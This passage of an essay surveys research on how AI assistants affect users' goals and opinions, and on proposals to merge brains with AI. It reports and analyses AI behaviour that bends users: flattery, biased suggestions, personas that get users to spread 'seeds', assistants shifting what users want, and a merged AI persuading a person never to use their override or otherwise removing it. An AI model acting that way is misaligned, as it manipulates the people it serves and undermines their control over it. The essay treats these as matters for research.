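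According to the essay, there is no apparent reason in principle why an AI system couldn't plan without ulterior motives, but a strong general planner may be hard to build without it acquiring some goals of its own. Its developers might also add some deliberately. A planner can also have milder biases, like a friend who would never suggest breaking the law. The essay describes these as much less worrying, because a limit on which plans someone will suggest is unlikely to turn into a pursuit of power. About a year later, one of its authors wrote that the essay had raised many more questions than it answered and that they had not got much further since.

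The researcher could check for ulterior motives by asking the same model for the best plan to get the new system released and then for the best plan to stop it. A planner with no stake in the outcome should try equally hard at both. If the second plan is weak, or ends in a compromise that releases the system a month later, she has some reason for suspicion. But the model's training data may contain more about launching products than about holding them back, so she would have to repeat the test on other decisions before concluding that the model has goals of its own.

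## Chat assistants and the goals of the people who use them

Most people who use chat assistants ask for an answer or a draft, read it, and usually accept it without testing the assistant for hidden goals, so open disagreement is rare. Experimenters therefore create disagreement secretly, by making the assistant wrong or one-sided, and compare what its users think or write with what people think or write without it.

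### Adopting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

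Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, and getting more wrong answers from it didn't noticeably lower their confidence.

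Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people were more accurate when the chatbot was correct than when it was faulty, with a Cohen's h of 0.82. Cohen's h is a standardised difference between two proportions, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

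The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Relying on the chatbot was also reasonable. Participants had no reason to expect sabotage, and if it was wrong half the time, they still solved about 51% of the problems on average, more than people working alone. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

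Many people could also resist the chatbot's wrong answers when they had a reason to. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. But among people in this group who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was still 85% when it was right and 41% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy didn't reliably depend on what it would have told them.

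All the participants were trying to find the correct answer, and nothing the chatbot told them changed that goal. They let it determine how they pursued the goal, but paying them to care more about the goal made them check the chatbot's work more carefully. This is a partly reversible loss of action control. It isn't yet evidence that an assistant can change what people are trying to achieve.

### Suggestions that favour one opinion

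Opinions are closer to goals, since a person's view of the death penalty affects how they vote. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards, often without their noticing.

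Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with 2,582 participants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 of them wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their attitudes afterwards were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The effect was weaker in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing.

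The second experiment is better evidence about control over goals, because the researchers measured people's attitudes weeks before they used the assistant. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of those with a biased assistant shifted towards the position it favoured, while the attitudes of those without one didn't change. Most people who saw the suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or straight afterwards, didn't reduce the shift.

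The researchers measured the shift only in the short term, so nobody knows how long it lasts. They also don't know what caused it. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their minds. If the last explanation is right, the effect could fade quickly. The experimenters also chose the assistant's bias, so the results show how a one-sided assistant can affect people but not how one-sided ordinary assistants are.

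Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this influence happens. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion typically appeared after the writer had paused for two seconds, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. The writer then turned to judging the suggestion, and if they agreed with its idea, they started from it in what they wrote next. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers controlled for text that writers had accepted directly.

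The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. That control is real, but people may seldom use it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly very lightly. Some paragraphs may have been accurate already, particularly when the model had the writer's own full paragraph to work from. But when the model had only a rating from 0 to 100, it had to supply the reasons itself, and writers still left more than 70% of those paragraphs unchanged.

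### Bias that grows without anyone wanting it

An assistant can also push people in a direction that nobody chose. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed sets of 12 faces to 50 people, each set for half a second, and asked whether the set looked more happy or more sad overall. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

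A new group of people then judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer to each, and could change their own. They answered "more sad" for 50% of the sets before they had seen any of the network's answers, and for 61% by the last block of trials. The 61% counts only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to that set, so they had learned to see the faces as sadder rather than copying the network.

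The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. A network can predict noisy labels well by favouring the more common answer. To test this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a small bias towards "sad", and its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they used random labels with the same small bias, its output was "more sad" every time.

Seeing other people's answers instead of the network's had no such effect. When the researchers presented the network as another person, bias grew to only 55%, so the increase seems to come partly from the network's consistent answers and partly from people's belief that the answers came from an AI. The experiment followed the bias through one cycle, from people to a network to new people. Any claim about how far it would grow if another network were trained on the new people's answers is a prediction.

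The bias in this experiment is a side effect of the coupling, like the extra discrimination from a hiring committee and its screening software. Nobody wanted the faces to look sad. A joint system's drift from what its user wanted is therefore weak evidence that the AI had a goal of its own.

People can learn accuracy in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm raised their estimates by about 2 points. Relative to how people had performed alone, the two effects were equally large, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes a similar contrast for gender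 stereotypes. Character descriptions from ChatGPT that reinforced stereotypes increased people's bias, while descriptions that challenged stereotypes reversed it.

### What never reaches the user

In all these experiments, people could see the assistant's contribution on the screen and judge it. The System 0 hypothesis holds that AI now also selects and arranges information before anyone consciously thinks about it, and so shapes what there is to think about. For example, someone who asks an assistant for the day's important news can evaluate the five stories it lists, but not the ones it left out. The name builds on psychology's distinction between System 1 (fast intuition) and System 2 (slow deliberation).

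Gutoreva and colleagues use the hypothesis to argue that conventional oversight of AI can't reach this level, which is part of their case for designing systems in which people and AI regulate each other. The hypothesis hasn't been tested directly. The writing experiments partly fit it, since suggestions affected which topics people wrote about, but people could see the suggestions, so ordinary reading might explain the effect. A direct test could give two groups assistants that differ only in what they leave out, then check whether the groups come to want different things without noticing that anything is missing, as happened to Otto when his notebook left out the museum.

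### A week of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for lost control in ordinary use. They had Anthropic's Claude classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it in one week of December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation could give the user false beliefs, or the user could leave moral judgements to the assistant or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

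Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day. When Sharma and colleagues also counted moderate cases, the share rose to about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health. It was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

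Relying on someone else's judgment can cause harm but often doesn't. Patients, for example, usually benefit from letting doctors make decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues therefore also searched for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then returned to the assistant and wrote something like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

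These regrets are disputes that became visible only after the user had sent the reply. Until then, the user and the assistant seemed to agree completely. The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the assistant. The measured rates are also imprecise, because Claude's ratings were usually within one level of a human's on a scale of only four levels, which is a fairly loose standard.

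Users' ratings give some evidence of what they wanted. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had higher approval than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Approval was much lower for conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values, which often included expressions of regret. Approval seems to depend on whether the user has noticed a problem, so it can't show that the joint system is following the user's goals when the user hasn't noticed one.

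This matters because companies use human preferences to train assistants. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI that flatters people can make them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else and make them trust and prefer the AI more. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores an assistant's replies during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training on such scores may therefore not cause disempowering replies, but it wouldn't reliably remove them either.

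Another explanation is that many people want to defer. Users commonly asked for a script or a verdict and seldom pushed back. Sharma and colleagues accept that the favourable ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to hand over some decisions. If someone finds it exhausting to word every message, letting an assistant do it may serve their goals well. The same request could come from someone who has stopped trusting their own judgement, and one conversation often isn't enough to tell these people apart.

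### Personas that people spread

In some of the severe cases, the assistant confirmed that the user was a prophet or a chosen one, and the user then made larger claims. Other users treated the assistant as a romantic partner and kept files to preserve its identity across conversations. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong essay by Adele Lopez, describes a more elaborate version of this.

Lopez found chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o from the spring of 2025 onwards, that had taken on mystical personas and claimed to have awakened. A user and persona often called themselves a "dyad". Users then published the personas' writing, such as manifestos, appeals for AI rights, and "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez interprets this as the personas getting users to promote the personas' interests, sometimes at the users' expense.

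She gathered the cases by reading many accounts, mainly on Reddit. This is a reasonable way to discover a pattern, but it can't show how common the pattern is, because it misses people who told nobody about their chatbot's persona. Public posts also may not include the whole conversation, and without it a reader can't tell whether the persona asked the user to spread its message or the user suggested doing so and the persona agreed.

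Even if the persona did ask first, that doesn't show that the underlying model wanted anything. The model may only have been continuing a story about an awakened machine, and in such stories the machine often seeks allies. Flattery could explain much of the rest. The user hints that the persona is special, the chatbot agrees, and each makes the other's next message more extreme. Sharma and colleagues found this kind of escalation in most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs.

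Selection could explain why the surviving messages so often include a request to pass them on. Suppose a thousand chatbots produce a thousand different personas, and ten of them happen to prompt their users to post a seed. Those ten will be over-represented online a month later, and some of the seeds will produce more personas that do the same. The personas don't need a goal of spreading for this to happen, just as chain letters spread without having goals.

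The test for a goal is persistence, as it is for a base model that leans one way. Researchers could give a seed to many fresh copies of a chatbot, paired with users who change the subject, decline to post anything, or ask for help with a tax return. If the persona fades, the user was probably keeping it going, but if it tries new approaches when the user refuses, a goal is the better explanation.

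### When the assistant changes what the user wants

The user in a dyad may sincerely want to spread the dyad's message and say that life has never been better. Whether the joint system serves the user's goals then depends on which of those goals count. The assistance games described earlier avoid this problem by assuming that what the human wants, θ, never changes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how they evaluate things, and each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The model also includes the probability

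T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

of reaching a new state of the world s′ and a new state of mind θ′, given the present ones and the assistant's action a. So an action can change what the person wants as well as what they get. Two states of mind may then disagree about which action is best, and nothing in the model determines which of them is right.

To see how this works, imagine that Nadia uses an assistant on ten Friday evenings. Each time, it can help her arrange to see friends or keep her talking at home. At first she wants to see her friends. After one evening of talking, she comes to prefer the assistant's company, and she goes on preferring it. Her two sets of values might look like this:

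| | Evening with friends | Evening with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's initial values | 5 | −2 |
| Nadia's changed values | 1 | 8 |

By her initial values, ten evenings with friends are worth 50 and ten with the assistant are worth −20. If the assistant keeps her talking, her values change, so that she ends up valuing those evenings at 80 and is glad it kept her at home. If it helps her see her friends, her values stay the same and she ends up with 50. An assistant that maximises her final satisfaction will therefore keep her at home.

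Another possibility is to count each evening as Nadia values it at the time. The first evening of talking is worth −2 and the next nine are worth 8 each, for a total of 70, against 50 for seeing friends. Over n evenings, talking is worth 8n − 10 and seeing friends is worth 5n, so talking is the better choice if the assistant plans four or more evenings ahead. Over three evenings, seeing friends is better, at 15 against 14. A short planning horizon would protect Nadia here, but it doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a user immediately but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

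One could also ask what Nadia would want on reflection, once she understood how the assistant had changed her. Suppose she would then value an evening with friends at 4 and one with the assistant at 3. The evenings with friends would total 40 and those with the assistant 30. But if she decided that the conversations were worth 5, the assistant's total would rise to 50, above the 40 for friends. Accounts of what makes a goal a person's own offer some guidance about which reflections to trust, but an assistant can't know in advance which value she would settle on. The model requires someone to choose one state of mind as the correct one, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this choice is a moral judgement that the mathematics can't supply.

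Current training methods implicitly determine whether a system serves a user's momentary, final or initial values. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly follows what users want at each moment. Training on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to using their final values, which gives the system an incentive to win people over by flattery or by hiding information. A company could also learn a user's preferences once and then optimise for them, which amounts to using initial values.

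Serving a person's initial values would have kept Nadia with her friends, but it isn't always the safe option. Suppose someone prefers to spend Fridays playing video games alone, and an assistant draws him into seeing friends, which he comes to love. The numbers could be exactly the same as in Nadia's case. Judged by his initial values, the assistant has harmed him, though most people would say it had helped. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial values might encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

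Serving someone's initial goals can change those goals. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet who no longer wants to be one, and keeps him writing poems.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which values count and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one permits an assistant to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no assistant, judged by every set of values the person could have. Suppose that without an assistant, Nadia would see her friends on six of ten Fridays and do something worth 0 to her on the other four, for a total of 30 by her initial values and 6 by her changed ones. Helping her see friends every week gives 50 and 10, so it passes. Keeping her talking to the assistant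 every week fails. Eight evenings with friends and two with the assistant give 36 and 24, which also passes, but with three evenings of talking to the assistant and seven with friends, the total by her initial values falls to 29, which fails.

This seems about right for Nadia. But with the same numbers, the rule would allow the man who plays video games only two evenings with friends. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows the assistant to do nothing at all.

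Their model also cannot directly represent people's preferences about their own preferences. Nadia might not mind gradually coming to prefer quieter evenings, but object to an assistant causing that change by keeping her in conversation. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one state of mind to another. Nadia's initial values could then rule out certain ways of changing her without requiring her to want the same things forever.

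## The proposal to merge human brains with AI

Nadia and her assistant exchange words on a screen, so she can at least tell which of them suggested staying in. Some founders of AI and brain-implant companies want to connect people to AI so closely that this distinction disappears. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, presents the idea partly as a safety measure. He hopes an AI that is part of a person will not turn against that person.

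### The case for merging

Musk explained his reasoning to Tim Urban for the 2017 Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, and he had concluded that warnings would not stop people from building it. He thought such an AI would be more likely to pursue goals contrary to human interests the more separate it was from people, and that slow communication would keep it separate. In his view, someone typing with two thumbs is so slow that a fast AI would go ahead without them.

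Musk therefore proposed a "tertiary layer" for the brain. In his account, the first two layers are the limbic system, which produces hunger, fear and other urges, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. The third would be a personal AI system in the cloud, linked to the brain by electrodes. He thinks people could experience this AI as themselves: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you."

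Urban points out that a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "My limbic system is hungry". In the same way, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would say that they had solved it. If the AI objected to their strategy at work, the two would really disagree, but Urban writes that "the debate will feel like thinking", like the inner struggle of someone who wants to work and also wants to put it off.

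Musk says the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet much of its work is getting the food, comfort and company that the limbic system makes people want. If the comparison holds, the AI's greater intelligence would likewise be used to get people what they want.

Musk also has a political argument that doesn't depend on how the AI feels. He imagines billions of people, each merged with an AI, making decisions about the future together. Spreading power that widely would make it harder for one person or AI to seize control.

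The idea "clicked" for Urban one night while he was rereading Musk's words, but he lost his grasp of it the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend. He also told Musk that even with a faster link, people would still think far more slowly than computers. Musk agreed that the link wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

### What exists in late 2026

In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE, the journalist Ashlee Vance says that Silicon Valley uses "the Merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Vance calls Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, the closest thing we have to a cyborg. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down, and his implant reads signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor.

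Musk wanted the merger to arrive before AI got too far ahead. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be able to use such devices in about 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by late November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. US regulators had just allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study that could support an application to sell the device. Newsmax's *Musk* (2025) had reported that Musk planned to begin high-volume production and fully automated surgery in 2026. Neuralink already had 21 participants in January, so it has added too few since then for implanting to be a high-volume business yet.

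Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures on communication speed. An able-bodied person using a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits a second, and several participants have reached that range with the implant. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is a large gain for someone who is paralysed, but most other people would need brain surgery just to match the speed of a mouse, so the implant doesn't yet remove the bottleneck that Musk complained about.

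Decoding attempted speech is faster. The Russian-language report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) says one participant produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%. Musk said in October 2026 that the technology could eventually exceed the speed of speech or typing. NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* describes this as a long-term ambition.

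The Russian report also describes a prototype that links an implant to an AI agent. Neuralink's engineers tested it over 72 hours at the home of a participant with ALS. The participant thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" and states a task, and the agent, Grok, takes over the computer to carry it out. The participant has goal control and Grok has action control. But Grok receives the command as a decoded sentence, much as it would receive a typed one. If 5.8% of the words were wrong and the errors were independent, a ten-word command would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.942¹⁰) of containing at least one error. An agent can often work out what a garbled command meant, but it may also carry out the wrong task.

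Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Merge Labs, a rival to Neuralink that is further from having a product. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with $252 million and thinks of its work "in decades rather than years". The company plans to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already started with phones, social media and search engines, a view close to the extended mind thesis. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that he wouldn't get an implant in his own head, but would like to think something and have ChatGPT answer.

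According to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026), OpenAI, which invested in Merge Labs, sees the difficulty as reconstructing a person's intention from noisy signals without inventing it. This problem already arises when AI copilots for brain–computer interfaces choose between two targets on a screen. It should be harder with thoughts, because there is no list of possible targets to choose from.

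### An AI that feels like oneself

An AI layer could feel like part of a person without sharing their goals. A few users of current implants have come to feel that the device is part of them, but those devices had narrow purposes that the users shared. Suppose a company that sells meals trains a dieter's AI layer. When the layer suggests a pizza, the suggestion feels like any other craving. If the suggestion had come from an advertisement, the dieter would have known who was behind it and could have discounted it. Urban similarly worries that a hacker could make someone with a brain interface feel strongly about a political candidate, and that the person might never find out that somebody else had caused the feeling.

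The inner debate that Urban describes may therefore put the person in a weaker position than an ordinary argument would, because the AI knows more, argues better and seems to speak in the person's own voice. Designers could mark the AI's contributions so the person always knew where a thought came from. But then the AI would be a voice in the head, which is how Urban kept imagining it whenever the idea didn't feel right to him.

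### Where the limbic comparison fails

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, objects that the limbic system isn't a cleverer planner than the cortex with different goals, whereas a misaligned AI would be. This is a good reply to the idea that disagreeing with the AI would be like resisting an urge. A craving can be strong, but it can't anticipate next week's resolutions and prepare arguments against them.

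Musk's own version puts the AI in the cortex's place, so it does make the new layer the more intelligent one. But the cortex and the limbic system developed in one body and will die with it. The cortex can't be transferred to someone else, and no company can retrain it overnight. An AI in the cloud could keep running without its user, and like Otto's adviser, it would have its own information and means of acting.

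The cortex doesn't always serve the limbic system. People go on diets, use contraception and take vows of celibacy. A dieter treats hunger as a problem to manage, and if a merger worked exactly as Musk describes, the AI might treat human wishes the same way. It would often satisfy them, but would sometimes plan around them for the sake of something the person didn't understand. This might be good for the person, as a diet can be, but the AI would have goal control.

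### How much a faster link would change

niplav argues that most proposals for merging only speed up the interaction between people and computers. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and correct it. If nobody knows what kind of feedback would make the AI safe, giving it sooner won't help much. The advantage is also a fixed multiple. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the AI cancels the gain by becoming twice as capable. Musk hopes for a link that is faster by orders of magnitude, but even a thousandfold gain would last for only about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

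A fixed gain can still matter when there is a deadline. A driver who can stop a car's computer within a tenth of a second may avoid a crash that a slower driver couldn't. A brain link might also carry information that people can't easily type. For example, niplav considers a system that presents outcomes to a person and reads how desirable the person finds each one. Such a system might detect a dieter's reluctance before it orders the pizza.

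That would help with misreadings, although niplav doubts that the brain stores its final goals separately from its habits and plans in a form an AI could use. But that wouldn't stop a system from trying to sell meals, and nothing in the split-brain cases suggests that a better connection would.

### The shrinking human share

A commenter on niplav's essay quotes a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which reports an older objection from Hugo de Garis. He argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, and the hybrid would hardly differ from an AI on its own. Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, thought that doing so would let people keep pace with AI for only another couple of decades.

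If the brain and the machine start out with equal processing power and the machine's power doubles ten times, the brain then supplies less than 0.1% of the total. But the brain's share of the processing doesn't determine its share of the control. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination without doing any of the driving. De Garis could be right about processing power, and a hybrid could still serve its human's goals.

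Competition makes the objection stronger. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, the machine needs a millisecond for each, and a person needs a second to approve one. The machine alone finishes in one second. If the person approves every step, the job takes nearly 17 minutes, but if they approve only the goal, it takes two seconds. A company with competitors would soon stop asking for approval of each step, though it could still let people choose the goal.

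Even human approval could become a burden if people no longer understood what they were approving. niplav expects people to become the bottleneck as AI systems get faster and use concepts that someone has to translate into human ones. Human–AI teams might then lose out to AI systems working without people. In a 2017 reply to Musk, an article in The Conversation similarly predicted that people may be useful at first for filling gaps in what machines can do, but that there may be less reason to include them as the machines improve.

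Competition could also change the human part instead of removing it. The survey mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might gain a large advantage from add-on modules that alter their values. Minds that refused the modules would fall behind. Each user might choose a module freely and end up with goals they would once have rejected.

### Removing the human

An AI with different goals would also have a reason to take power away from the human it had merged with. niplav points out that the AI can't fully achieve its goals if the human can interfere with them or with its actions. A machine with almost any fixed goal has the same reason to avoid being switched off. Safety researchers call such steps convergent instrumental strategies.

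The AI could stop the person from using their override without physically harming anyone. It could persuade them never to use it, or make the consequences of using it too severe. A link that can write to the brain might give the AI further ways to influence the person. niplav notes that people have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, whereas the brain probably has no comparable defences against direct influence on its neurons.

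This objection assumes that the AI is a maximiser, meaning that it always prefers more of what it values, however small the gain. Suppose the person would block one action in a thousand. A maximiser has a reason to remove that veto whenever it would lose less by doing so than it would gain from the blocked action. A system that aimed only for a good enough result might leave the veto alone. niplav states this assumption and defends it by arguing that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives.

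The other objections don't depend on the AI maximising anything. A dieter could mistake the influence of an AI layer trained to sell meals for their own craving. The limbic comparison fails for any AI that has separate goals and the means to pursue them. A faster link has the same limits whatever the AI is like, and competition between people could reduce the human share even if every AI followed its instructions exactly.

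The same commenter quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who doubts that merging could lead to an aligned AI, since one would basically need an aligned AI to merge with in the first place. That seems right if an AI is either fully aligned or a dangerous maximiser. Merging has a better chance with a system between those extremes, one that roughly shares a person's goals, tolerates correction, and could learn the rest of those goals from closer contact with the person.

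### An extension that works like a brain

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also includes a reply to the objections about goals. It may be possible to build an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain and integrate it gradually. Someone who extended their mind this way might stay roughly human-like and keep their original values. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently from it might change those values.

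One recent invention goes some way towards this by using living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which engineers would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would write to them. The neurons would only connect the brain to another system, which could still be an ordinary AI with whatever goals its training had given it.

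Shared architecture also doesn't guarantee shared goals, since human brains all have much the same architecture and people disagree constantly. The gradual integration is probably more important. New tissue that learned everything as part of one person's life would bring no goals from earlier training. But it would also lack the abilities that an AI gets from such training, which are the reason for merging with an AI.

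### Links that only read

niplav thinks the fear of direct takeover would disappear if an AI could read from the brain but not write to it, although the AI might still learn about human psychology faster. It could still influence the person through what it showed them on a screen.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay from MIT, bases its case for AI in brain interfaces partly on which brain areas a device reads. The strongest speech decoders read areas that plan and produce movement. The essay compares this to repairing a broken wire between intention and action, and says that it leaves private thoughts untouched. It would restrict commercial devices to these areas unless a patient gave informed consent to more. People may keep some control even when a decoder reads other areas. The essay cites an experiment in which volunteers could deliberately disrupt the decoding of language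 from their brain scans by thinking about something else.

The essay supports only medically supervised devices for serious conditions and makes no case for enhancing healthy people. It argues that withholding such a device from someone who is fully conscious but unable to speak is not a neutral choice. It expresses more concern about systems that both read and stimulate the brain, because they could shape mood and decisions. A device that keeps learning could also drift from the behaviour its makers tested, without the patient or doctor noticing.

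These limits would make a brain link safer, but they would also rule out much of what Musk wants. An AI that only reads commands for movement can type a message or run a computer, as Grok does, but it can't add a thought to a person's inner debate. Someone could still come to feel that such a device was part of them, but its advice would reach them through their eyes and ears, as other people's advice does.

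### The AI-Symbiont simulation

Researchers can't ethically test a merger on people, and the technology isn't mature enough. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the MIT Media Lab, therefore uses a language model in place of the person. A second program, the "AI-Symbiont", reads and changes the model's internal activity.

The method, activation steering, generally works by comparing a model's activity on contrasting inputs. The difference gives a direction, v, which a program can add to the activity, h, while the model works:

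h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. The model did better when the Symbiont pushed in a direction that suited the task, which the researchers call augmentation, and worse when the direction was unsuitable, which they call amputation. The harm was larger than the benefit, and they suggest that the same might be true of brain stimulation, with the risks of bad alignment substantially exceeding the benefits of good alignment.

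This is weak evidence about brains. Brains and language models both spread information across many units, and researchers can decode and alter some of it. But a brain reorganises itself over months of stimulation, and a patient can complain or ask a doctor to stop. The asymmetry could also arise because a system that already solves 80% of a set of problems can gain at most 20 percentage points but can lose 80, so most interference with it will do more harm than good.

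The simulation also measures only how well the model performs, so it can't show whose goal the model serves. To study control, researchers could give the model one goal and the Symbiont another, let each respond to the other over many rounds, and see which goal the outcome followed. This experiment would still test two programs rather than a human brain and an AI.

### What happened to the mitochondria

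Musk calls merged people "symbiotes", and some advocates of merging treat biological symbiosis as a model for it. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into other cells and became part of them. Now neither can live without the other. Multicellular bodies also arose when cells that could once survive alone came to depend on each other. On this view, conflict between a person and an AI would fade once each needed the other, because anything that harmed one would harm both.

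This is the best reply to the objection that an AI with a separate origin will always have separate goals, since the bacteria had a separate origin too. It doesn't require the two sides to start with the same goals, but it does require each side to depend on the other. In the earlier bargaining example, the person came to need the AI much more than the AI needed them. Designers could build an AI that needed human input to work, but a competitor could leave that requirement out.

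Sceptics reply that the more capable partner comes to dominate. A better planner can steer towards situations where it has even more influence, and a hybrid that spends less time consulting its human part may outcompete one that spends more. This prediction is uncertain because it assumes that nobody enforces a common rule against dropping the human part, and people do sometimes protect those who can't compete.

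Mitochondria give the sceptics some support. They lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria keep only 37, and the nucleus now holds the genes for nearly all the proteins they use. The partnership's extreme stability doesn't mean it has preserved what the bacteria did when they were free-living. People in the mitochondria's position might survive as a necessary part of a system whose goals they no longer set.

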